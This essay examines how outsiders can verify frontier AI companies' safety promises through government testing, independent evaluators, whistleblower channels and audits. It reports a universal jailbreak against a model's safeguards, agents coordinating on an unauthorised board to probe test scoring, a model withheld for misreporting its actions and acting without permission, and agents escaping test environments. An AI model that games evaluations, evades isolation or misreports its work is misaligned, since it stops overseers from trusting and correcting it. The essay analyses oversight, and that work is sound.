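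Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model's safeguards. In about ten hours, its staff developed a universal jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests when they allowed 200 attempts at each. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was about 0.75%, since 1 − (1 − 0.0075)^200 ≈ 0.778. The safeguards would then stop more than 99% of single attempts, but an attacker who could try 200 times would usually succeed. Both the company and its critics could therefore cite the test accurately to support their case. OpenAI supplied the requests, so the result also depended on which ones it chose.

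CAISI used the model to find previously unknown bugs in real software. Government testers can therefore find out what a model can do, often better than private testers can. They are less able to check whether a company kept its promises, because testing a model doesn't show whether the safety group met, who approved the release or how many employees used the model first.

METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, published independent reports on the Hugging Face breach in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, the same number that California's complaint later alleged. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test scored their work. No system card would have contained these findings. But neither organisation had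 the power to demand OpenAI's records, and a company with more to hide might not have cooperated.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Embedded evaluators could watch a company make decisions, including those about models it never releases. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, they could have seen how widely OpenAI used the model and when the company adopted its reading of the framework. However, evaluators who work in a company's offices may come to share its assumptions, and may hesitate to publish a finding that would end the arrangement. Useful terms would include a right to publish without the company's approval and a fixed period during which the company can't dismiss the evaluator.

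Without other evidence, outsiders depend on what companies choose to explain. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a newspaper interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company did not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This supports the view that OpenAI withheld the model for safety reasons.

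The European AI Office has the strongest routine access. It could compare the full reports it receives from signatories of the Code with their public system cards and see what a company left out of the public version. The public mostly can't check whether the AI Office does this well. State attorneys general in the US usually start with less information and act after something has gone wrong. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announces that it has joined fourteen other states in demanding answers about the breach, but such a demand has less force than a subpoena.

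### Whistleblower channels

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has broken a promise about its internal conduct. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its response, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. These rules make it difficult for a middle manager to hide a complaint. The directors can still ignore it, but the employee can then go to the Attorney General.

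SB 53 mainly protects whistleblowers who manage critical safety risks, so it may not protect an engineer on another team who notices that a promised test never took place. In the EU, people can report anonymously to the AI Office through an online channel that opened in November 2025. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### What the Illinois audit will check

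From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit of developers' procedures, not their safety, so a developer with weak controls can do better than one with strong controls.

Suppose a developer promises to search its logs every week for signs that agents have left their test environment. It runs all 52 searches, but its search tool is poor and misses every escape. It should still pass the audit, because it ran the searches it promised. A second developer makes the same promise and catches every escape with a better tool, but skips two searches. The auditor should report a failure, even though the second developer has better control of its models.

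An audit of this kind is still worth having, since many commitments fail because nobody did the work. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor with access to internal records could find out how many employees used the model and which safeguards were in place. But the auditor would also have to decide what the requirement meant, and one who accepted OpenAI's explanation of its own wording would probably find no breach.

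The audit's value also depends on what the developer promises in its legal framework, because the auditor can check only the promises the developer has made. If OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework in Illinois, as it does in California, the auditor will find a promise of "appropriate safety mitigations" but no fixed requirement like the one that caused the dispute.

California has no equivalent audit for frontier developers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify" and write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". This suggests that the means to verify companies' claims are still incomplete.

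Two California bills address the supply of auditors. AB 1405 provides for a public registry of AI auditors. Companies can use a registry to find an auditor, and others can use it to learn whether that auditor has a record of misconduct, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This protection would have given companies a strong reason to seek outside checks, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have had to be willing to withdraw its approval from certifiers that passed unsafe developers.

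### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The temptation is larger if the auditor also sells the developer other services. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

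There is experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

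A state could require each large AI developer to pay into a fund, with a public agency assigning auditors at random and repeating part of their work. Few organisations know enough to audit a frontier developer, so the agency would have to choose from a short list, and some candidates would already have ties to the company. Repeating an audit is also harder than repeating a physical measurement, such as of smoke emissions. The agency could start by checking simple facts, such as whether a promised test took place and whether its date matches the company's records.

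An evaluator funded by donations rather than company fees can still have conflicts of interest, because it needs the company's permission to see the next model and its staff may hope to work there. The company can also weaken an audit by limiting what the auditor may examine or by publishing only a summary. An audit report is therefore easier to trust if it states who chose the auditor, who paid, what the auditor asked to see and what the company refused to show.

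Auditors also need standards. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies have much of the expertise such a body needs, but they would be writing the rules for their own audits. If the standard were weak, even an auditor with no financial ties to a developer would have to pass any developer that met it, unless people outside the industry could reject the standard first.
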